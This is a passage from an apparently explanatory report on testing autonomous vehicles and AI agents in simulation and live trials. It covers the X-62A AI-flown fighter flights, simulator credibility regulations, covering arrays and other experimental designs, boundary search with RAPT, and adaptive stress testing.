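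The team also replayed the six unsafe track runs to see what had gone wrong. In four of them, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, which ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Findings like these give engineers something to fix, even when the distances don't match.

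### AI pilots in a real fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to be flown by software and to imitate other aircraft. A safety pilot on board can take over, and an automatic safety system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. AI agents normally go through software-in-the-loop and then hardware-in-the-loop simulation before they fly the aircraft, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The X-62A is a stand-in for future uncrewed aircraft, and the Department of Defense's guidebook places it late in a sequence that begins with simulated physics and small, cheap drones.

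In December 2022 AI agents from two programmes made 12 flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. They flew a real jet with simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had skipped its planned tests on smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reports no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he calls normal when moving from simulation to live flight.

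By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 flights, and AI agents had fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Officials declined to say how often the AI won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

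Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the most specific account of a difference between simulation and flight. In it, an engineer at the company writes that the two "do not match one-to-one". The company's agents had trained on millions of simulated dogfights a day, but in early flights they closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. Pilots suggested tying the closing speed to the distance from the target. Engineers built that rule into the training, and precision and safety improved in later tests. The simulated physics may have been wrong, or the training score may never have penalised a fast approach. A more accurate simulator would fix the first problem but not the second.

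In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School trained dozens of agents to dodge missiles in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. They hoped an agent that could cope with many slightly wrong versions of the aircraft would also cope with the real one. The best agents moved up through increasingly detailed simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A over about six flights, Aerospace America reports. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and describes how engineers recreated an agent's in-flight behaviour in the simulator so they could correct it within hours.

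The participants said the agents mostly did what they expected. Once, an agent trying to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down, and the crew floated out of their seats. The manoeuvre startled the crew, but the agent may have done exactly the same thing in simulation. Testers can check by replaying the same starting conditions in the simulator. If the agent repeats the manoeuvre there, the simulator was right, and the testers had either missed the odd behaviour or not asked whether it was acceptable.

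Until recently the AI pilots relied mainly on simulated target information, so the flights tested flight physics more than real sensing. In April 2026 an agent used a real infrared sensor to pursue a T-38 jet, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights.

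The X-62A flights are good evidence that agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter under close supervision, but much weaker evidence about failures. These accounts come mostly from the developers and their sponsors, and they don't quantify the gap between simulation and flight. In Have Remy, the agents that flew were the ones that had done best in simulation, so the flights can show that successes carry over to the aircraft, but not whether failures do. Testing that would require flying agents or conditions that had failed in the simulator, with enough altitude and a safety pilot ready to intervene. Fremont and colleagues ran this kind of test on the track. An agent may also have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, in which case its high score will not carry over to the aircraft.

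### Rules on simulator credibility

Regulators have begun to demand evidence about simulators as well as about vehicles. The European Commission's regulation judges a simulator's credibility by five properties: what it can do and with what risks, how well it reproduces the target data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and how well it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The assessment must end by defining the limits within which a manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence, which is close to accrediting it for a stated use.

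Much of the regulation is about record-keeping. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, trace each result to its version, and document its validation methods and acceptance thresholds. Without these records, nobody could tell which old results to discard after the model is repaired. The manufacturer must also justify its confidence in the people who validate and run the simulator. The Commission has amended the regulation since 2022, and the current consolidated version dates from March 24, 2026.

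On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, including Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A companion regulation on vehicle approval, provisionally No. 185, is still pending. The Secretary-General received the draft on July 28, and governments have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so it can't be adopted before late January 2027.

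The credibility requirements also apply to track and road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This makes sense, because a track test also imitates the road. At GoMentum, for example, the dummy moved in a straight line and started when someone finished a countdown.

The UN rules rely less on fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring after sale, according to a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group in a session report collected by GlobalAutoRegs. This leaves room for different vehicles and simulators, but it makes the assessors' job much harder, because they have to judge evidence from a simulator that the manufacturer chose and validated. For military systems, the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends independent, government-owned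 simulators to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. Car regulators could seek similar independence, for instance by choosing some of the matched runs themselves and withholding the conditions until the manufacturer has frozen its simulator's version. Monitoring after sale gives them a further check, since an incident on the road can reveal a simulator error that no matched run exposed.

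## Covering the conditions with a limited number of runs

Suppose the harbour team's list has grown to 20 factors at four levels each. The team can run only a tiny share of the 1.1 trillion combinations, so it needs a design, which is a rule for choosing the combinations to run. The right design depends on what the team wants to know. Measuring how much wind affects landings takes a different set of runs from finding the one combination of ice, low battery and late messages that makes a drone crash into the water.

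### Factorial designs

A full factorial design runs every combination of factor levels. It reveals the effect of each factor and every interaction, meaning any case where the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Even with two levels per factor, such as calm and strong wind, 20 factors need 2^20 runs, or just over a million. Full factorials make sense for a handful of factors that earlier runs have shown to matter.

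A fractional factorial design uses a balanced subset of the full set of combinations. For example, half the runs have strong wind, and within that half each of the other factors is at its high level as often as at its low one. The team can then compare average results in strong and calm wind without the other factors distorting the comparison. Thirty-two runs are enough to estimate the separate effects of 20 two-level factors and find out which ones hardly matter.

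When a campaign runs only a small fraction of the possible combinations, one factor can change in step with an interaction between two others. Statisticians call this aliasing, and no analysis of those runs can separate the two effects. Suppose a four-run design gives the drones a low battery only when the wind and the pad are both good or both bad. If the drones fail in those runs, the cause may be the low battery or the way wind and pad combine.

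Many engineers start from a default setting and change one factor at a time. That avoids aliasing, but it never puts two unusual conditions in the same run.

### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength t is a list of runs in which, for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears at least once. Here is one of strength 2 for four two-level factors:

| Run | Wind | Pad | Battery | Radio messages |
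|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm | dry | full | prompt |
| 2 | calm | icy | low | late |
| 3 | strong | dry | low | late |
| 4 | strong | icy | full | late |
| 5 | strong | icy | low | prompt |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of levels. A full factorial would take 16 runs. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), five is the fewest that can cover every pair in this case. But no run combines strong wind, ice, a low battery and late messages, so the runs would miss a failure that needs all four.

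Covering arrays save more runs as the number of factors grows. *A new construction of strength-3 covering arrays using linear feedback shift register* (Moura, 2013) presents an array that covers every three-way combination of ten two-level factors in 13 runs, where a full factorial needs 1,024.

Software can build such arrays one factor at a time. It starts with every combination of the first t factors, then adds the next factor, choosing its levels so that the existing runs cover as many new combinations as possible. It adds runs to cover any combinations still missing, then moves on to the next factor. Engineers can also tell the software which combinations are impossible, such as an icy pad at 30 degrees. One method in NIST's collection of research on autonomous vehicles accounts for such dependencies between conditions. Its developers tried it on driving conditions from ISO 21448 and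 on a scenario where another car cuts in on a highway. They needed fewer test cases and missed no dependencies.

### Twenty factors at four levels

There are 1,140 ways to choose three factors out of 20. If each factor has four levels, any three factors have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of levels, which gives 1,140 × 64 = 72,960 three-way combinations in total.

Each run contains one of the 64 combinations of any three factors, so a three-way array needs at least 64 runs. Arrays of exactly 64 runs exist for up to six four-level factors. With more than six, some combinations have to repeat, and the array gets longer. Moura's construction covers up to 21 four-level factors in 127 runs; the best array known before it had 152. The harbour team can delete one column and use the other 20. At 30 seconds a run, one machine would finish in just over an hour.

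The construction uses a repeating sequence of the numbers 0 to 3, in which a fixed rule computes each number from the three before it. Sliding a window 21 numbers wide along the sequence gives 63 different runs, and a run of all zeros makes 64. These cover most three-way combinations, and adding the 63 runs written backwards covers the rest.

Random runs are less efficient, and a short formula gives the difference. If each run picks every level at random with equal chances, it misses a particular three-way combination with probability 63/64. After N runs, the expected number of missed combinations is

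72,960 × (63/64)^N

| Random runs | Three-way combinations missed, on average |
|---|---|
| 127 | 9,874 |
| 300 | 648 |
| 600 | 6 |
| 712 | 1 |

After 300 random runs the team could truthfully report 99 per cent coverage while 648 combinations had never occurred.

Whether this matters depends on how long each run takes. If a real operator has to take part for ten minutes per run, 127 runs take 21 hours and 712 take nearly five days. The difference is trivial for fast simulations. The 20 factors have about 159 million six-way combinations, and about 77,000 random runs would be expected to miss only one. A thousand machines could complete those runs in 40 minutes. Covering arrays are therefore most useful for slow, accurate simulators, hardware on a test bench and live flights.

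Finding the smallest known array has become harder. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that the standard list, which the mathematician Charles Colbourn maintained for many years, ended in 2025 after he retired, although archived copies survive. NIST offers ready-made arrays, but most are larger than the best known. Someone may also have improved on 127 since 2013, but saving a few more runs would make no practical difference for the harbour.

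### How many factors it takes to cause a fault

A three-way array is a sensible choice only if most failures need no more than three particular conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in a series of the agency's studies between 1999 and 2004, one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A program that fails when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, for example, has a two-factor fault. In one web server, single values caused roughly 40 per cent of the failures and pairs caused another 30 per cent. Combinations of up to three values accounted for almost 90 per cent in total.

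An early NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, put the maximum number of factors involved in a failure at four to six across six studies, but called the data "certainly not conclusive". NIST's later *Our Research Program* says that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six. If no failure needs more than t factors, an array of strength t will trigger all of them, provided the tested levels include those that cause the failures and the failures occur every time those levels are combined. NIST says that in several studies such arrays needed 20 to 700 times fewer tests than exhaustive testing to find as many faults.

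These figures probably undercount complicated failures, because a failure is reported only if someone runs into it and works out its cause. If a failure requires seven factors to each be at one particular level out of four, and all levels are equally common, it will occur in one situation out of 16,384. Users may never see it, or may see it once and be unable to reproduce it. Such a failure has many more chances to occur during years of service than during testing.

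When a run fails, the team still has to find out which conditions were responsible. A failed run with 20 factors contains 1,140 three-way combinations, any of which could be the cause. The team can rule out those that also appear in a successful run, provided the responsible combination causes a failure every time. *BayesFLo* (2024) refines this by giving each combination a probability of being the cause, starting from what engineers already suspect. The paper tests the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance program with 12 inputs and a known fault that appears only when three of them take particular values. In that test, the two inputs that describe the separation between aircraft were initially treated as twice as likely as the others to be involved in the failure.

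### Whether the figures apply to learned components

NIST's fault data come from conventional software, where there is a plausible reason for the pattern. Programmers write conditions such as "if altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2", and few conditions involve more than a handful of variables. NIST's researchers looked at 7,685 such conditions in avionics software and found that the number of variables per condition followed a distribution similar to that of the faults.

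A neural network has no such conditions. A network that processes camera images computes its answer from many thousands of pixel values at once, and a failure can depend on more than six of them. The harbour team's factors also describe a scene only coarsely. Two images that both count as "fog, wet pad, moored ship" can differ in glare and viewing angle, and the network may recognise the pad in one but miss it in the other.

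The researchers behind the fault data recognise the problem. In slides for a workshop at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak of NIST note that measures of how much code a test exercises do not work for neural networks. They want testers to measure coverage of input combinations and sequences instead, but list empirical studies only as planned. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) claims only that these methods "can add confidence" in autonomous systems.

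Some experiments support using combinations to choose data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody and Lanus (2022) treated simple features of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as factors. They found that they could use combinatorial coverage to select test sets that strain a model and training sets that make it more robust. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model.

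In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study of how the frequency of each combination in the data affects the performance of several classical learning algorithms. Uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it.

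These studies show that combinations matter to learned models, but they do not establish a maximum number of interacting factors, and the case for a three-way or six-way array depends on such a maximum. The harbour team can reasonably rely on the NIST figures for its hand-written rules on landing order and battery reserves. For the camera software, the team can use an array to choose the scenes but should render each scene many times, with different light, angles and backgrounds.

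Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, propose also using coverage to describe the conditions a model can handle and to recognise when the model is leaving them. This use does not depend on the NIST figures. The harbour team could list every three-way combination in a year of weather and traffic records and check which ones its runs never included. It should next run the missing combinations that are common on the quay.

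### Designs that fill the gaps between levels

A four-level array tests wind speed only at 0, 5, 10 and 15 metres per second. For continuous factors like this, the team can instead use designs that spread the runs over the whole range.

A Latin hypercube with 129 runs divides the range of every factor into 129 equal slices and uses each slice exactly once. The team shuffles the order of the slices separately for each factor and lists them in columns, so that each row gives the settings for one run. Wind speed now takes 129 different values, and eight or nine of them lie within 0.5 metres per second of the threshold of 12 metres per second, where the drones begin to break off their landings.

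Shuffling can create chance correlations between factors. With 20 factors there are 190 pairs, and in 129 runs the strongest chance correlation among them will typically be about 0.25. If strong wind happens to go with a low battery, the team will struggle to tell their effects apart. Designers have therefore searched for Latin hypercubes in which every such correlation is close to zero, called nearly orthogonal Latin hypercubes. Thomas Cioppa and Thomas Lucas of the US Naval Postgraduate School found one that fits up to 22 factors into 129 runs.

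A Latin hypercube has a fixed size, and adding a few runs later spoils the even spacing. Sobol sequences avoid this. For the first factor, the sequence puts a point in the middle of the range, then in the middle of each half, then of each quarter, and so on. Other factors get the same fractions in different orders, chosen so that the points also spread out across combinations of factors. After 64 runs, each factor has one value in each of 64 equal slices. If the team has time for more, it can extend the sequence to 128 runs and keep the first 64.

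Random sampling leaves clumps and gaps, but it is the easiest design to run on many machines, and the team can stop at any time. It can also draw conditions in proportion to how often they occur in reality, so it is the natural starting point for estimating failure probabilities.

| Design | Runs for 20 factors | When to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 1.1 trillion at four levels | A few important factors remain | Size |
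| Fractional factorial | 32 at two levels | Most factors probably do not matter | Aliasing |
| Three-way covering array | 127 at four levels | Runs are expensive and particular combinations may cause faults | Nothing between the levels |
| Nearly orthogonal Latin hypercube | 129 | Most factors are continuous, or the team wants to fit a surrogate model | Hard to extend |
| Sobol sequence | Any number, preferably a power of two | The budget is uncertain | Some pairs of factors are patchy in short sequences |
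| Random sampling | Any number | Runs are cheap, or the team needs failure rates | Clumps and gaps |

Teams often combine these designs. The harbour team could use a fractional factorial design to drop the factors that hardly matter, then a Latin hypercube for the remaining continuous factors and a covering array for categorical ones, such as the type of fault. Dropping factors early is risky, because a factor with no effect on average may still matter in one rare combination.

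### Data farming

Military analysts call the large-scale use of such designs data farming. The US Marine Corps began the practice in the late 1990s with simple combat simulations that ran in seconds, and NATO research groups later took it up. The name contrasts with data mining, in which analysts search existing data, because data farmers decide which data they want and generate them in a simulator. They run a designed set of conditions on many machines, look at the whole range of outcomes, including the oddest, revise the model or the question, and run the simulations again.

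Combat simulations usually contain chance events, so analysts repeat each set of conditions with different random numbers. With 129 sets of conditions and 100 repeats each, the harbour team would have 12,900 runs, which 1,000 machines could finish in about six and a half minutes.

Repeating one set of conditions a hundred times shows how often the drones fail under that set, but not whether they fail under conditions between the sets tested. Suppose a failure occurs only when the wind is between 11.9 and 12.1 metres per second, the battery is in the lowest quarter of its range and arrivals are in the closest quarter of theirs. About one random set of conditions in 1,200 meets all three requirements. The 129 sets have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, however often the team repeats them, whereas 12,900 different sets would include about 11. A team looking for rare behaviour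 should therefore use most of its runs on new conditions and repeat only those that look suspicious.

### Harmful behaviour on a rescue vessel

*Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, 2025) uses designed experiments to look for harmful emergent behaviour in an autonomous boat made by the Norwegian company KONGSBERG. In the simulated mission, the boat receives a distress call and has to find the vessel that sent it. A run succeeds if the boat detects the vessel. The results came from KONGSBERG's simulator, which the company's engineers had calibrated with tests at sea.

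The researchers began with 12 factors, including wind, waves, visibility, the boat's camera settings and its drift from its reported position. A two-level fractional factorial of 16 runs suggested that six of them mattered. The researchers fitted a regression, which adds up a separate effect for each factor, and it explained 93 per cent of the variation in the results. They took this as a sign that the estimates were trustworthy, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a regression with 12 effects would on average explain 80 per cent of the variation in 16 runs of pure noise.

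Next, the researchers gave each of six environmental factors five levels and used a balanced 25-run design for each camera resolution. The boat missed the vessel once with the low-resolution camera and seven times with the high-resolution one, a result few people would expect. The researchers did not look for the cause, but they recommend changing the design or the operating procedures, for instance by switching to low resolution in difficult conditions.

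They then examined small areas around suspicious points with eight-run designs. In one area, the high-resolution camera missed the vessel in six of the eight runs. This design aliased the vessel's distance from its reported position with the interaction between wind and waves, so the runs could not separate their effects. The distance was 3.55 kilometres when only one of wind and waves was at its higher level, and 2.75 kilometres otherwise. A full factorial of 64 runs in the same area produced 40 failures and showed that several factors interacted, although the researchers had expected such interactions to be unimportant. The small design gave a good estimate of the failure rate, 75 per cent against 62.5, but was a poor guide to the causes.

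With the low-resolution camera, the boat missed the vessel at one point where the experts expected success. The researchers tested eight points around it and kept halving the distance. The boat found the vessel every time until the distance fell to 0.08 per cent of each factor's range, which is 0.016 metres per second for wind. It then missed every time.

Haugen and colleagues put the probability of failure in the area they had searched at 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. That estimate holds if the failure depends on the exact value of one factor. If all six factors have to be that close to the failing point, the probability is below one in 50 billion, and a few dozen runs would almost certainly have missed it. The failure may therefore depend on only one or two factors, or the space may contain a great many small failure regions. The failure may also be an artefact of the simulator, such as a camera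 image falling between two time steps. Changing one factor at a time from the failing point would help to show which explanation is right.

The study took 259 runs, where full factorials would have taken 52,315. The researchers say that changing one factor at a time from the default settings would have found none of the failures. This strongly supports using designed experiments for a first look that takes few runs. Some of the failures may not be emergent, because the researchers count any failure that their experts did not expect as emergent. Missing a distant vessel in high waves, for example, may only reflect the limit of a camera.

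In *A Procedure for Exploring Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior in Complex Systems*, Haugen, Muller and Kokkula (2024) turn the method into a routine for the company. Experts choose the factors and their ranges, software sets up and analyses the runs, and the team uses a regression to decide where to look next. The team repeats this until it knows in which conditions the system meets its target. The company can then set different requirements for different conditions, such as finding a vessel within four kilometres in good weather but only two in bad. An earlier study at the company found designed experiments 5 to 50 times more effective than the company's usual tests at detecting harmful behaviour, although the researchers already expected the behaviour. The company had not yet used the complete procedure on a project. Haugen and colleagues recommend the method for systems that are not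 safety-critical and when resources are limited, which rules out relying on it alone for most vehicles and weapons.

### Order, timing and narrow failures

All of these designs treat a run as a row of fixed settings, so full coverage of the settings does not show which orders of events have been tested. Suppose a harbour run includes a radio dropout, a gust and an operator's override. A covering array ensures that some run contains all three, but perhaps only one of their six possible orders leads two drones to claim the pad. With ten events, the number of possible orders rises to more than 3.6 million.

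Testers can apply the same idea to the order of events. With ten events, they can choose a small set of runs so that any three events occur in each of their six possible orders in at least one run, with other events allowed in between. They then don't have to run every order of all ten. This set doesn't cover when each event starts or how long it lasts, but testers can vary those as continuous factors in a Latin hypercube.

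Narrow failures, such as the drones' trouble in winds of around 12 metres per second, are just as hard to plan for. Adding levels to a covering array helps, but the number of runs rises quickly. Going from four levels per factor to eight raises the minimum size of a three-way array from 64 runs to 512, and the wind levels are still about two metres per second apart. Space-filling designs sample each factor more finely, but they cover combinations of three factors only sparsely. A failure that occupies 1 per cent of the range of each of three factors takes up a millionth of the space, so 600 evenly spread runs have less than a one in a thousand chance of landing in it.

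The team can improve its odds by choosing later runs based on earlier ones, as Haugen and colleagues did to narrow down the conditions in which the boat missed the vessel. This works best when nearby runs give some warning, such as a drone that lands safely but uses far more charge than usual. The team should therefore record whether each run failed and how close it came to failure. The rescue boat's simulator reported only whether the boat had found the vessel, so every run outside the pocket counted as a complete success.

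## Searching for the conditions where behaviour changes or fails

A search that learns from earlier runs can reach a rare failure much sooner than random runs would. Suppose a drone runs out of charge over the water only after five setbacks in a row, each with an independent one-in-ten chance. Random runs would produce all five about once in 100,000 attempts. But each setback uses extra charge, so a search can track progress towards the failure if the team records the remaining charge. It can vary the start of the flight until the charge drops more than usual, which takes about ten runs, then keep that start and vary what comes next. Repeating this for each setback would reach the failure after about 50 runs. A fixed design can't do this, because the team chooses all its runs before seeing any results.

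The Range Adversarial Planning Tool searches for conditions where a system's behaviour changes, whether or not anything goes wrong, while adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for the system to fail.

### Mapping performance boundaries

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help US military test ranges choose the few live tests they can run. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version. RAPT searches for performance boundaries because live tests are most informative where the outcome is in doubt.

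Engineers first define a state space, which lists the factors to vary and their ranges. They also define a score tree. The laboratory's tree for an underwater vehicle has mission success and safety success at the top, separate scores for waypoints, survey tasks, obstacles and forbidden areas below them, and measurements such as the closest distance to an obstacle at the bottom. Thresholds turn the measurements into passes and fails, which combine into the scores above them. The harbour team could split "all four drones landed safely" into scores for separation, touchdown and remaining charge. With a score tree, engineers don't have to combine everything they care about into a single number, which is often the hardest part of setting up a search.

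RAPT then runs a random first batch and fits a surrogate model to the results. The early version used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both the score at an untried point and how uncertain that estimate is. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, introduced a cheaper model that looks only at the completed runs nearest to each candidate:

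value of a candidate = (variance of its neighbours' scores)^g × (average distance to them)^v

High variance suggests a boundary is near, and a large distance means nobody has tested that region yet. The settings g and v balance the two. Suppose both are 1. Half of the runs nearest to candidate A failed, which gives a variance of 0.25, and they are 0.1 away on average, so A scores 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. One in ten of the runs nearest to candidate B failed, which gives a variance of 0.09, but they are 0.4 away, so B scores 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036 and RAPT would run it first. After each batch, RAPT refits the model and chooses again.

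With pass-or-fail scores, this formula gives zero to any candidate whose neighbours all passed or all failed, however far away they are. A small pocket of failures surrounded by successes can therefore go undetected until a run happens to land in it. Reserving some of the runs for a Sobol sequence would be sensible, because it keeps filling the gaps regardless of the results.

Once the runs are complete, RAPT sorts them into groups that performed alike. Two pass-or-fail scores give at most four groups. For continuous scores, RAPT uses a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. A second algorithm separates runs that performed alike but lie in different parts of the state space. RAPT then finds each run's nearest neighbour in a different group and, if the two are close enough, reports them as a boundary pair.

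A boundary pair is two nearly identical situations with different outcomes, so an engineer has few possible causes to check. In one pair that Mullins describes, the main relevant difference was the time window in which an underwater vehicle had to surface and transmit data. In both runs the vehicle failed to find a way past a barrier and left to transmit. With the shorter window it left earlier, wasted less fuel at the barrier and completed its mission, but it later ran low on fuel and crossed a forbidden area to get home. An engineer could easily have read the transmission requirement without expecting it to affect the vehicle's route home.

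### How well the boundary search works

Mullins first tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries he knew. With two inputs, it took 500 samples to cover 90 per cent of the boundaries, while a Sobol sequence took 1,100. With three inputs, the search took 12,100 samples and the Sobol sequence 26,200. The search needed less than half as many samples in both cases, but adding the third input meant that both methods needed more than 20 times as many samples as before.

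Irrelevant factors also hurt the search, because two runs can look far apart when they differ only in something that has no effect. When Mullins added up to ten irrelevant factors, the basic search did little better than a Sobol sequence. A modified version estimates how much each factor matters and shrinks the ranges of those that matter little. Its precision (the share of samples that fell near a boundary) dropped by only about 15 per cent.

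Mullins then compared this version with a Sobol sequence on an 18-factor underwater mission, using a million runs for each. After he removed impossible scenarios, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, about 883,000 and 850,000 runs remained, respectively. The search put about 20 per cent fewer samples on the most common kind of boundary and at least 50 per cent more on each of the others, but its samples were only about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average. This gain is useful for finding rare behaviour, but it is much smaller than in the tests on simple functions. The developers had deliberately given the vehicle poor decision-making so that it would show a range of behaviour, and a better vehicle would probably have fewer boundaries to find.

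Those simulations gave the same result each time a scenario was run, whereas real vehicles face shifting currents and imperfect sensors. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added random currents and navigation drift. The vehicle had to explore two survey areas and return to a recovery point while avoiding an obstacle and a forbidden area. It could detect the obstacle by sonar, but it could avoid the forbidden area only by knowing its own position. The researchers generated 40,000 scenarios by varying five factors: the starting time, and the latitude and longitude of the obstacle and of the forbidden area. They ran each scenario ten times, for 400,000 runs in all.

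Runs of the same scenario often ended differently. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, missed part of its mission on another and entered the forbidden area on a third. Its planning software did not allow for navigation error, so even a little drift could spoil a run. The boundary between success and failure was a wide band of scenarios in which either could happen.

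The researchers used these results to build simple one- and two-input functions with the same kind of noise, then compared the adaptive search with a Sobol sequence on them. The adaptive search sampled the boundaries better when the band was narrow. Its advantage shrank as the band widened and disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.35, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1. At that level, a run a third of the way across the space from the boundary still gives the wrong outcome about 30 per cent of the time. The search then spreads its runs evenly, as a Sobol sequence does, which is reasonable when the results contain almost no pattern.

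Random failures across the whole space are harder to handle, because each one looks like a boundary and the search places more runs near it. Mullins found that the search lost much of its precision as the rate of such failures rose from zero to 10 per cent, although it still beat the Sobol sequence. The harbour team could repeat suspicious runs a few times before using them to choose new ones.

Continuous measurements also help reveal changes in behaviour. With pass-or-fail scores, Mullins and colleagues found boundary pairs in which the vehicle behaved almost identically but happened to graze a forbidden area in one run. When they clustered the runs by distance to the waypoint and the recovery point, they found pairs in which the vehicle turned back at different times. These boundaries stayed in place as the drift increased. By working down the score tree and splitting large groups into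 smaller ones, they cut the time needed to find boundaries for all 66 measurements from about two hours to about 20 seconds.

### Boundary tests in the water

In November 2017 the laboratory tried five boundary pairs on a real vehicle at the Navy's test range in Keyport, Washington. The team had time for only 24 runs in the water, and Mullins describes how it chose the pairs from 120,000 simulated scenarios. Before the trial, the team simulated 2,000 small variations around each chosen scenario and found that most of the chosen scenarios were much closer to a boundary than they had appeared in the original runs, and that some were close to boundaries nobody had noticed.

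The simulator's tidal data had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed was also off. One pair of scenarios still reproduced its simulated behaviour in repeated runs, and another did so on the single attempt the weather allowed. In a third, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint on the expected side of the boundary but then followed a different route. In the remaining two pairs, both scenarios at first produced the same behaviour. The team found the boundary by using versions it had prepared that were further apart, with different time windows or battery levels.

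The trials show that boundaries found in simulation can exist on a real vehicle, though their positions can shift. For live tests, testers should therefore choose pairs far enough apart that a modest error in the simulator won't put both on the same side of the boundary. Pairs that are very close together are best for explaining a change in behaviour, but they are unreliable as live tests.

### Finding the most likely failure

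*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. A failure is almost always possible, so a search for crashes alone will tend to return ones that no software could prevent, such as when an oncoming car swerves into the vehicle's lane at the last moment.

The method treats the search as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects what is possible later. At every step, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. The system under test responds and the simulated world moves on. If x_t is the disturbance at step t, s_t is the state of the simulation and p is the probability of that disturbance in that state, the goal is to

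maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided the run ends in a failure.

The algorithm learns by reinforcement, using a reward with three parts:

- For each disturbance, it receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing.

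Logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, which suits an algorithm that adds up rewards. Suppose one harbour crash needs three gusts, each with a one-in-ten chance, and another needs a radio fault with a one-in-a-million chance. The natural logarithms total about −6.9 for the first crash and −13.8 for the second, so the crash with the gusts scores higher. The bonus for causing a crash has to be large enough, or the algorithm will score highest by choosing ordinary weather and never causing one. The penalty for missing guides the search before the algorithm has found any failure.

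Many simulators don't let outside software read or change their internal state. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled version of the collision-avoidance software and couldn't see its memory, so they controlled the simulation through random seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same gust or turn from the same situation, so the search algorithm can return to any point in a run by replaying the seeds that led there.

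The possible runs form a tree, with a branch for each seed tried at each step. The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four operations:

1. It follows existing branches from the start, choosing those that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it leaves the part of the tree it has explored, it adds a new point.
3. From there, it completes the run with random seeds.
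4. It uses the total reward to update its estimate for every branch along the way.

At each point, the algorithm chooses the seed with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n)

Here Q is the average reward that followed the seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed there, and c sets how much it explores. A rarely tried seed gets a larger bonus. There are far too many seeds to try, so the algorithm also limits how quickly it adds new ones. With the researchers' settings, a point has about 25 seeds after 100 visits. At the end, the algorithm returns the seeds of the best run it found, and engineers can replay them to watch the failure.

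Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of any other single failure. But they warn that the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar failures, but not the most likely overall, in which case the limit is wrong. Even a correct limit is a poor guide to how often the system will fail overall, because many less likely failures can together be more likely than the most likely one.

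### What the search found in ACAS X

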